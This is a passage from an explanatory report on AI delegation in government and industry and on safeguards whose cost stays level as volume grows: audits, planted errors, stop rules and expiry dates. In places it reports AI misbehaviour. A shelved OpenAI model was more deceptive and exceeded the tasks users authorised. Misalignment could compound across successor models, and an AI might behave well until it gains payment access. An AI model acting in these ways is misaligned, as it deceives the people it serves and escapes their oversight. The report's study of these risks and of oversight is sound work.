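An agency can repay a debt but may not be able to repair the damage the debt caused. Other decisions can't even be partly reversed. If a company publishes a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't delete every copy. A flawed model could also help train its successor. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that today's rare misalignment could "compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

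For such decisions, the number of attempts matters as much as the error rate:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of decisions)

If one decision in 100,000 goes disastrously wrong, the risk of at least one disaster is 1% over 1,000 decisions and 63% over 100,000. A system with a tenth of the error rate that makes ten times as many decisions is no safer overall. Better models therefore won't necessarily make rapid delegation safe, because institutions tend to use a system more as it improves.

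Delegating an irreversible decision should require stronger evidence on error rates and a better chance of catching errors before they take effect. Where nobody can get that evidence, a person should take the irreversible step, even if the AI does everything leading up to it. Read strictly, the test would forbid delegating any irreversible decision, which would be a mistake because people make irreversible errors too, and so does an agency that leaves someone waiting until it is too late.

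### Is the danger moving too fast or too slowly?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives the most pessimistic account of where this could lead. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI replaces those contributions, people lose much of their leverage, even if they can still vote. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, and each step may look reasonable. Companies that refuse to delegate decisions to AI lose to companies that do, and the winners can use their wealth to influence the laws and culture that might have restrained them. By the time people notice that institutions no longer respond to them, they may lack the means to change course.

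The backlog cases support one part of this argument, since they show that an office that lets its staff shrink can find it hard to return to human decisions. But Michigan's courts and lawmakers eventually forced the state to pay its victims and restore human review, and YouTube brought reviewers back voluntarily. These institutions still needed workers and answered to voters or customers, so Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the real test comes when they no longer do. The main disagreement is whether laws, elections and ownership would keep institutions responsive without that economic dependence, and evidence from benefits agencies can't settle it.

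Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. METR's results fit this view, as does the small rise in software releases that Demirer and colleagues found despite a large increase in new code. If organisations continue to limit the pace, there is time to reform them. Kapoor and colleagues consider society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence.

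Yet organisations sometimes change quickly. Claude's share of research leadership at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and Medicare launched WISeR about six months after announcing it. Slow adoption is reassuring only if it comes from careful testing, but much of it comes from old computers and difficult procurement rules, which a determined minister can bypass.

That possibility is central to the case for faster government adoption. Supporters argue that agencies that avoid AI now will adopt it in the next crisis, when they have the least time to test it, few staff who understand it and little power to bargain with vendors. In the meantime, a government without good tools may be unable to supervise AI companies or respond to problems that AI creates. Agencies that start early with low-stakes work can learn how often a system fails and build expertise before they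 need it.

The Social Security Administration's use of software to check judges' drafts is a good example of what these supporters want. Their argument is weaker as a defence of hurrying in general. Early success could make officials comfortable with a system and lead them to extend it to work it hasn't been tested on. A government also needs time for approvals and training, even when a tool is ready in advance. The strongest version of their argument is therefore that agencies should start testing sooner, without lowering the standard for putting a system in charge.

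### Cyberattacks that arrive faster than people can respond

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was nearly eight times the spring rate, and experts think many of the attacks involved AI. Such attacks used to be associated with governments, but Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, note that criminal groups and political activists now run them too.

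Attackers can deliberately lengthen the queue of alarms that security analysts must check. Suppose a company's software raises 1,000 alarms a week, of which ten are real attacks, and an analyst needs 20 minutes for each. Checking them all takes 333 hours, about a full week's work for eight analysts. If an intruder can copy the customer database in 15 minutes, an alarm that waits an hour is too late to prevent the theft, however carefully the analyst reads it. In that case, requiring a person to approve every response could guarantee that the defense fails.

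The company could let software disconnect any suspicious laptop for half an hour. The 990 false alarms would interrupt about 500 hours of work a week, which is annoying but reversible. The company shouldn't let the software disconnect a computer that monitors patients in intensive care, where a false alarm could kill someone. Automated defence passes the test most easily for actions like disconnecting a laptop, because the company can measure the false alarms and reverse each disconnection in seconds.

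AI companies also automate the search for attackers among their users. Zhang and colleagues describe how Claude rates the safety of each conversation after responding and gives it a priority score for human review. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. However, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, so people can review only the highest-priority conversations. The comparison with another classifier also can't reveal attacks that both systems miss.

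The National Cyber Security Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. A company that hasn't installed last year's updates may gain more from installing them than from giving an AI control of its network. But updates have a backlog too. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in important software, an Anthropic model found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in cyber defence had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Using AI to write and test fixes seems hard to avoid, but a faulty update sent to every customer at once could cause as much disruption as an attack.

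### When AI companies held back

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. An acceptance threshold is meant to stop the release of a model that falls short, and OpenAI kept to its threshold even though a delay could send customers to a rival.

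OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to sell a model that deceives its customers, so the decision doesn't show that it would choose safety over its commercial interests if they conflicted completely. The commercial cost was limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Withholding a model from customers doesn't by itself prevent a company from using it internally, where it might write code or help train the next one.

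Anthropic delayed an earlier stage. It put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive argues that AI developers need to slow down enough to build the technology safely, though he opposes stopping. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his explanation that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

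The effect on when dangerous AI arrives may be much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is low partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. But it measures how much extra time the world gets, while Anthropic's stated aim was to make one model safer. A six-week delay that prevented a theft would be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

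Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay had that effect. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and already planned to spend the time on later stages. The independent evaluators who have begun working inside the company could help answer that, if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

Amodei also wants a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable new model to improve its future ones. If every company had to wait, none would fall behind its competitors by waiting, and evaluators would have time to test each model before it helped build another. Lifland reports that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.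 Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts them no more than 6 to 12 months behind in most cases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days fits within that lead. Lifland believes making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China.

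## Which safeguards keep working as volume rises

Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their research. The wait would be the same length whether the model then did a thousand tasks or a billion. Human review, however, takes more staff time with every case. An office that spends half an hour checking each AI-drafted ruling needs 5,000 hours for 10,000 rulings and 50,000 hours for 100,000. A backlog puts the most pressure on safeguards that require work on every case, because skipping them frees the most time.

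Safeguards also differ in whether anyone notices when they are skipped. A ruling can't go out without the referee's signature, so somebody soon notices if it's missing. But if the referee signs without reading, the ruling goes out as usual and nobody knows. A sign-off rule therefore does much more to ensure that referees sign rulings than that they read them.

A safeguard is most likely to keep working as a backlog grows if the total effort it takes stays roughly the same and if work can't proceed when staff skip it. The safeguard lawmakers use most, requiring a person to review each decision, usually meets neither condition.

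### Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law with suitable protections, or has the person's explicit consent.

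A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software produced. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument after a lender received negative information from it and refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA wouldn't tell her how it weighted her data and said that lenders made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided explaining the score by calling it preparation, and the lender generally couldn't have explained a calculation it had never seen.

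The court looked at how people used the machine's output, which is a much better test of a human check than whether the procedure includes one. But the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks used the scores, as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. Someone challenging a benefits agency would need similar evidence, such as how often its staff depart from the software's recommendation. Even that can be ambiguous, because a high acceptance rate may reflect accurate software or careless staff.

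In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Beyond Simplification* (2026), a critique by the digital-rights network EDRi, argues that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could also treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

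National governments have since resisted the first change more than the second. A compromise text from April 2026, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition but clarifies that automation can be necessary for a contract even if it isn't the only way to decide. That would make it easier for a lender or an online employer to make decisions without human involvement, though those affected could still ask for human intervention.

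The main argument for the Digital Omnibus is that it would save money. Its supporters promise savings of €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*), and an Irish minister said it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The member states agreed their position in October 2026, but the European Parliament hadn't yet agreed its own, so Article 22 still applied in its original form.

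### The AI Act's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies design the software. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

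These requirements cover what a reviewer is able to do, but Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors the reviewer must catch. The awareness requirement is particularly weak, since developers who had heard of security problems with coding agents didn't seem to approve the agents' actions any more carefully.

Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This duty is much clearer, but it doubles the work per case. It also doesn't apply to policing, border control and asylum where the two-person check is disproportionate under the law, and volume in these areas can be very high.

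The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit assessment. AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), presents the change as a step towards competitiveness and legal certainty. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives a more practical reason in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*: companies were worried about the shortage of technical standards and guidelines. That is a reasonable ground for some delay, since it is hard to comply with a duty when nobody has worked out how to measure compliance. But the agencies and companies that bought AI in the meantime didn't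 have to wait for the standards.

### Britain's right to complain afterwards

The UK has moved much of the legal protection for people subject to automated decisions from before the decision to after it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may fully automate most significant decisions. They must tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a shift from a prohibition to a "right of challenge with safeguards", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

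Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A lender could therefore automate a loan refusal fairly freely, but an agency automating a disability benefit decision would need the person's explicit consent or a basis in law, along with a substantial public interest. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates the changes to 5 February 2026.

The new right to ask for human review takes less staff time because few people use it. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 5% of them ask for a review. Staff would review 50 of the mistakes, and the other 950 would stand. If the law required a proper human check before each refusal, staff could catch many more mistakes, but they would also have to read every correct refusal.

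Under UK law, an automated process remains "solely" automated unless there is "meaningful human involvement". To meet this test, according to the legal publisher Chambers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the test inconsistently.

The Act also allows a minister to declare, with Parliament's approval, that a particular kind of human involvement is or isn't meaningful. A minister could use that power to require a minimum level of checking or, if facing a large backlog, to declare that a quick look is enough. So far, the government has promoted the new rules as giving organisations more freedom. *Automated Decision-Making*, by the law firm Wiggin, reports that the government called them a "more permissive framework".

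### Australia after Robodebt

The commission that investigated Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to audit them. More than three years later, Australia still has no such law. In July 2026 the government gave its Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

In the meantime, the health department had built a system that reversed the usual roles of people and software. From November 2025, human assessors visited older people and recorded their needs, and a tool then calculated how much help at home the government would fund. The assessors couldn't override it. Some people asked to be reassessed because their health had got worse, and the tool put them at a lower level of support.

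By July there had been 834 requests for internal review. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), even the reviewers could only order another assessment, after which the system would decide again. "Human involvement" is a poor description of a safeguard because, in this process, a trained person had met the applicant but had no power over the result.

The Senate passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it. By September the government had conceded an override, but only in aged care and only for "clearly incorrect" results, according to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has proposed one standard for the whole government that would require human override for high-risk decisions and a right to quick review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that her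 bill would implement both of the commission's recommendations.

Another bill would let Australia's disability insurance scheme automate more decisions, including those that call for discretion or judgement. Its title, "Securing the NDIS For Future Generations", suggests that cost is part of the motive. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, wrote on LinkedIn that automated decisions would become harder to review.

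A right to review also helps only people who know they have something to challenge. Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, looked at the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that four disclosed doing so. Its report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, recommends that agencies also publish their policies on when and how they use automation. A public list costs about the same to maintain whether an agency makes a thousand automated decisions or a million.

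### California and Nevada

California passed a law on AI in medical insurance after reports like those about Cigna and UnitedHealth. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or reduce care on the grounds that the patient doesn't need it. The reviewer must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and any AI tool must also use that information rather than rely only on data about groups of patients.

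This is one of the better legal definitions of review because it specifies what the reviewer has to look at. A doctor who signs refusals in batches without opening the files would clearly violate it. But the law sets no minimum review time, and California does set deadlines for insurers' answers, so a short-staffed insurer still has more reason to worry about late answers than careless reviews. Regulators could change that by demanding logs of when a doctor opened each file and for how long.

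Nevada lawmakers are preparing a bill for the session that starts in February 2027. Route Fifty's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* reports that the proposal covers transparency and bias in automated decisions. Senator Edgar Flores, who chairs the committee behind it, wants to ensure "there is a human that ultimately is making these decisions". Nevada's referees already sign every ruling, so a law that required only that a human make the final decision might change nothing about unemployment appeals.

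Senator Dina Neal has a more useful aim, which is to find out how often the state's systems failed when a person should have stepped in. Neal says nobody has reviewed this, and plans to ask for an audit if agencies say everything is fine. A broader AI bill from Neal died in committee in 2025 after business, the police and school employees opposed it. One Republican member worries that the new bill could conflict with President Trump's executive order against state regulation of AI.

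In all these places, people arguing for weaker or later rules have mostly cited cost, competitiveness or organisations' freedom, and seldom a backlog. Backlogs matter more once a rule is in force, because each of these laws lets the office decide how long a review should take.

### Software that can approve but not refuse

An office can reduce the review it needs by automating only decisions that do little harm when wrong. Since 2018 Canada's immigration department has used machine learning to sort visitor visa applications, first from China and India and later from other countries. The software can find a straightforward applicant eligible, and an officer then checks for problems such as a criminal record. The software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and all other applications go to an officer.

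Suppose the department receives 100,000 applications and the software finds 40,000 of the applicants eligible. If each of those would have taken an officer 15 minutes, the software saves 10,000 hours, which officers can spend on harder cases. It will also approve some people an officer would have turned down, but no applicant is refused a visa because the software misread a bank statement.

One-sided automation, in which software can approve claims but not refuse them, also improves the institution's incentives. A benefits agency loses money when it wrongly pays someone, so it has a good reason to look for the fault, whereas the claimant bears most of the loss from a wrongful refusal. Staff also can't easily skip the human check on refusals, because the software doesn't produce any for them to sign.

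Immigration lawyers and researchers have criticised the Canadian system. The software was trained on officers' earlier decisions, so groups that officers used to approve easily now get quick answers, while others keep waiting. Officers who know that the software can approve applications may also be suspicious of those it sends to them.

Preventing a machine from refusing visas doesn't ensure that a person considers each refusal properly, because officers may be in a hurry. Canadian officers have used a separate tool called Chinook, which shows applications in a spreadsheet and offers standard wording for refusals. Lawyers blame it for hasty refusals with generic reasons, while the immigration department says that officers make every decision.

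An institution should automate whichever answer, yes or no, it can correct more easily. Yes is sometimes the riskier answer. When software examines a photograph of a mole, the dangerous mistake is wrongly clearing the patient, and in a software company it is approving a faulty change. The number of cases left for people will still grow with the total, but more slowly.

### Limits on each reviewer's workload

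American laboratories that examine cervical smears have had a legal limit on workload for decades. In the 1980s, newspapers reported that technicians paid by the slide were rushing and missing cancers. Congress passed a law in 1988, and the rules under it limit each technician to 100 slides in 24 hours. Laboratories must also recheck at least 10% of the slides that technicians judge normal.

Regulators then relaxed the limit for technicians using new software that picks out the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. A slide counts as half if the technician looks only at those parts, so a technician could get through up to 200 in a day. Elsheikh and colleagues reported in 2010 that accuracy fell significantly when technicians using one of these systems examined more than 100 slides a day. Benefits agencies could easily make the same mistake if they counted an AI-drafted ruling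 as half a case without measuring how much attention it needs.

The patent examiners described earlier are another reason to expect limits to help, since the same examiners made different decisions when they had less time. A limit also makes a staff shortage visible. A referee who needs 30 minutes to check a ruling and spends seven hours a day checking can get through 14 a day. An office with 100,000 rulings a year would need about 32 referees working 220 days each. If rulings doubled but staff didn't, managers would immediately see a queue form. Without the limit, the same shortage could lead to 15-minute checks that nobody outside the office knew about.

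Software can enforce the limit by refusing to open a fifteenth case, but a referee could still sign the first fourteen in ten minutes without reading them. The limit is also expensive because the office has to hire more referees as volume rises, and if it can't, people wait longer. The limit works best where the institution can slow the arrival of new cases, as a software company can with its own coding agents.

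### Planted errors

Airports test their X-ray operators with a technique called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The operator is supposed to press a button on seeing it. The machine then reveals that the object was artificial, and the operator's record shows how many of these objects they have found.

Planted cases make threats less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect, and they measure whether people are paying attention. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback helped people catch more rare targets afterwards.

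The main weakness of planted tests is that people may learn to catch only what the testers plant. In 2015, American news outlets reported that undercover government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered body scanners and searches as well as X-rays, so they don't measure how well threat image projection works. But an operator's score on images of guns in bags would have been little help in predicting whether a checkpoint would find an object hidden under a tester's clothes.

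A benefits office could test its referees by planting mistakes in the files they review. It might take an old case, remove a doctor's letter from the AI's summary of the evidence and put the file in a referee's queue. Omissions would make the best tests because made-up legal citations are easier to spot. The office should use closed cases, or automatically recall the ruling after the referee signs it, so that no claimant receives a decision with a deliberate mistake.

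About 100 planted cases would show the whole team's catch rate to within about ten percentage points, however many real cases it handles. If each planted case takes half an hour to prepare and another half hour to check, the test takes 100 hours. It works only if managers want the result, because an office can stop planting cases without anyone outside noticing. Managers should also use the results to judge the process before judging individuals, or referees will spend their time trying to spot the planted cases.

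### Rechecking 300 cases

An office can measure what reviewers catch by planting errors, but it needs to audit a sample of completed cases to find out how many mistakes remain after review.

Suppose 1% of an office's finished rulings are wrong. Any ruling that the auditors pick at random then has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 300 rulings in a sample are right is:

chance of no errors = 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

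If the auditors find no errors in 300 cases, the office can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. If 2% of the rulings were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.2%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the sample size, gives nearly the same limit of 1%.

The total number of cases hardly matters. A sample of 300 is about as informative for an office with a million rulings as for one with 10,000, provided that the selection is random. This makes the audit sample unusually resistant to a backlog:

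| Cases decided | Hours to recheck 300 at 30 minutes each | Hours to review every case at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 150 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 150 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 150 | 500,000 |

One person could do 150 hours of checking in about a month. Reviewing 100,000 cases in full would take that person nearly 30 years.

#### What a sample misses

A sample can easily miss rare disasters. If an error occurs once in 100,000 cases, a sample of 300 has about a 0.3% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding a single disastrous ruling among 100,000 cases, an office would have to recheck 95,000 of them. Audits are therefore a poor defence against an AI system that behaves well until it gets access to a payment system. An institution has to limit that kind of harm in advance, for instance by requiring a person to release any payment above a certain size.

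An overall error rate can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose an AI summary tool makes errors in 20% of interviews that used an interpreter for one language, and those interviews are 2% of the total. These errors add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate, and a random sample of 300 from all interviews has a 30% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 300 from that language alone would contain about 60. An office should therefore sample separately each group where it suspects a problem, although each added group makes the audit more expensive.

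The auditors make mistakes too. If they catch only half of the errors, finding none in a sample of 300 shows that the error rate is below about 2%, not 1%. They should reach their own decision from the file before they see the AI's draft or the referee's signature. Auditors who start from the draft may overlook the same missing letter that the referee overlooked.

The Home Office's own checks detected the drop in quality when it hurried to clear old asylum claims, but rechecking cases doesn't force anyone to respond to a decline, especially when the prime minister has promised to clear the queue within a year.

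### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stop rule makes the response to errors automatic. Before launch, an office might decide to pause its AI tool whenever a monthly audit of 300 rulings finds eight or more errors. If 1% of rulings are wrong, the audit would trigger a pause by chance in about 1% of months, or roughly one year in eight. If the error rate rose to 3%, the chance of a pause in any given month would be 68%. At 5%, it would be 98%.

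Eight is a compromise. A lower limit would catch problems sooner but would also pause a good tool more often, which harms the people waiting. The main benefit comes from choosing the number before anyone is under pressure, because a manager with 40,000 appeals outstanding can always find a reason to wait for another month of data. The Swedish breast-screening researchers set their minimum cancer detection rate in advance.

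An automated system in Australia did stop, though without such a clear rule. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the government began suspending some of its most severe welfare penalties for jobseekers because of an error-ridden computer system and failures to carry out social security policy properly. The penalties were due to resume in late October 2026, more than two years after the suspensions began. The employment department says it is making the necessary changes to the system and improving training, but advocates say it hasn't shown how it fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions.

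That pause may have lasted because it created no queue. When an agency stops imposing penalties, people keep their benefits and nobody waits for an answer. If Nevada paused its tool during a recession, appeals would pile up from the first day. A stop rule for that kind of work needs a plan for the cases that keep arriving, such as having referees still write some rulings by hand or arranging to borrow staff.

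The disagreement in Australia also shows that the rule should cover restarting the system. Otherwise the agency that wants it back decides whether the system is ready. A sensible condition would be a clean audit of 300 new cases by someone outside the department, published before the system resumes.

### Approval that expires

A stop rule works only if someone collects the evidence, but an expiry date takes effect even if everyone forgets about it. The tool loses its authorisation on a fixed day unless the institution makes the case for renewing it. England's three-year recommendation of the skin cancer software DERM works this way.

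An expiry date for an AI tool requires one evaluation per period, however many cases the tool handles. It also protects the audit if renewal requires publishing the tool's error rate, because an agency that stops measuring errors will then lose the tool.

However, renewal can become routine. When Congress expanded surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001, it gave several of them an expiry date, then extended them repeatedly for well over a decade. The dates did force lawmakers to reconsider the powers and eventually ended some of them. The last of these provisions lapsed in 2020 because Congress and the president couldn't agree.

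AI tools may be harder to give up once an office has reduced its staff. Any time limit on their use should therefore be short enough that the people who did the work by hand are still there when it expires. The EU's late change to the AI Act shows that governments can move a deadline when meeting it becomes inconvenient, though they have to do so in public.

### Appeals that put the decision on hold

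If an appeal suspends a decision, the person affected keeps the benefit, or doesn't have to pay the alleged debt, until someone has heard the case. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cut off their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court held that the Constitution didn't require a prior hearing for disability benefits, partly because recipients were less likely to be destitute. It also weighed the risk of error and the cost of extra hearings.

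Suspending a decision during an appeal shifts the cost of delay from the person appealing to the agency. Suppose an agency stops the $800 monthly benefit of 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and an appeal takes ten months. Without a suspension, those 100 people go without a total of $800,000 while they wait. With one, the agency keeps paying them that amount. If 40 of them lose, $320,000 has gone to people who weren't entitled to it, and the agency may never get all of it back.

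That is a real cost, but it gives the agency a strong reason to reduce both its errors and its backlog. Halving the wait would save $160,000 in payments to people who later lose their appeals. The safeguard also can't fail unnoticed under a backlog, because the decision stays on hold while an appeal waits. Without this protection, Michigan tried to recover pandemic benefits while appeals were pending, which ended in a costly settlement.

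Suspension does nothing for people applying for the first time, who have no payment to keep. It does little for people who never learn of a decision, such as some of those MiDAS accused of fraud. It also encourages weak appeals, because even someone who expects to lose gets another ten months of payments. Chatbots make such appeals easier to write, so an agency would need enough staff to dismiss hopeless ones quickly.

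### Combining them

Safeguards that take little staff time can't replace review, because an audit corrects only the cases it includes. If 2% of 100,000 rulings are wrong, a sample of 300 will find about six of the 2,000 errors. The people affected by the rest get no help from the audit unless the office acts on the result.

The audit can still show where review time would do the most good. An office with 100,000 rulings a year could recheck 300 every quarter and plant 100 errors. This would take about 1,000 hours a year, or 2% of the 50,000 hours needed to review everything. If the results showed that referees caught most errors in medical cases and hardly any in routine ones, the office could move their time to the medical cases, much as Meta sends its riskiest code changes to people. It might also train referees in the particular tool, as Pakistan did with its judges, and then plant more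 errors to see whether the training worked.

A stop rule would require a response to bad results, and an expiry date would make it hard for the office to stop collecting results. Appeals that pause a decision and a ban on automated refusals would protect people in the meantime. Few institutions seem to have combined these measures for AI, so the evidence for most of them comes from older work such as screening baggage and reading cervical smears.

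| Safeguard | Cost as volume grows | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of every case | Rises with every case | Ranges from careful code review to refusals signed in 1.2 seconds | Nobody notices when a reviewer signs without reading |
| Human review on request | Rises with the number of challenges | Appeals exposed errors in Michigan and Australia, but slowly | Most people never challenge a decision |
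| Software approves, people refuse | Rises with the number of harder cases | Canada has used it for visas since 2018; little is public about accuracy | People can still refuse too quickly, and sometimes approval is the dangerous answer |
| Limit on cases per reviewer | Rises with every case | Accuracy fell at high workloads in cervical screening | Needs more staff or a longer queue, and can't guarantee attention |
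| Planted errors | Roughly level | Laboratory support from searches for rare targets; long use in airports | Reviewers may learn to catch only the planted kind |
| Audit sample | Level for each group sampled | Sound statistics; Home Office checks detected a fall in quality | Misses very rare errors and doesn't force a response |
| Stop rule | Level to run, but a pause costs more when volume is high | The Swedish screening trial set a limit in advance | Hard to obey without staff to take over |
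| Expiry date | One evaluation per period | England's three-year approval of DERM is still running | Renewal can become automatic |
| Appeal that suspends the decision | Rises with the number of appeals and the wait | Long-standing legal protection for some US welfare payments | No help to new applicants, and an incentive for weak appeals |
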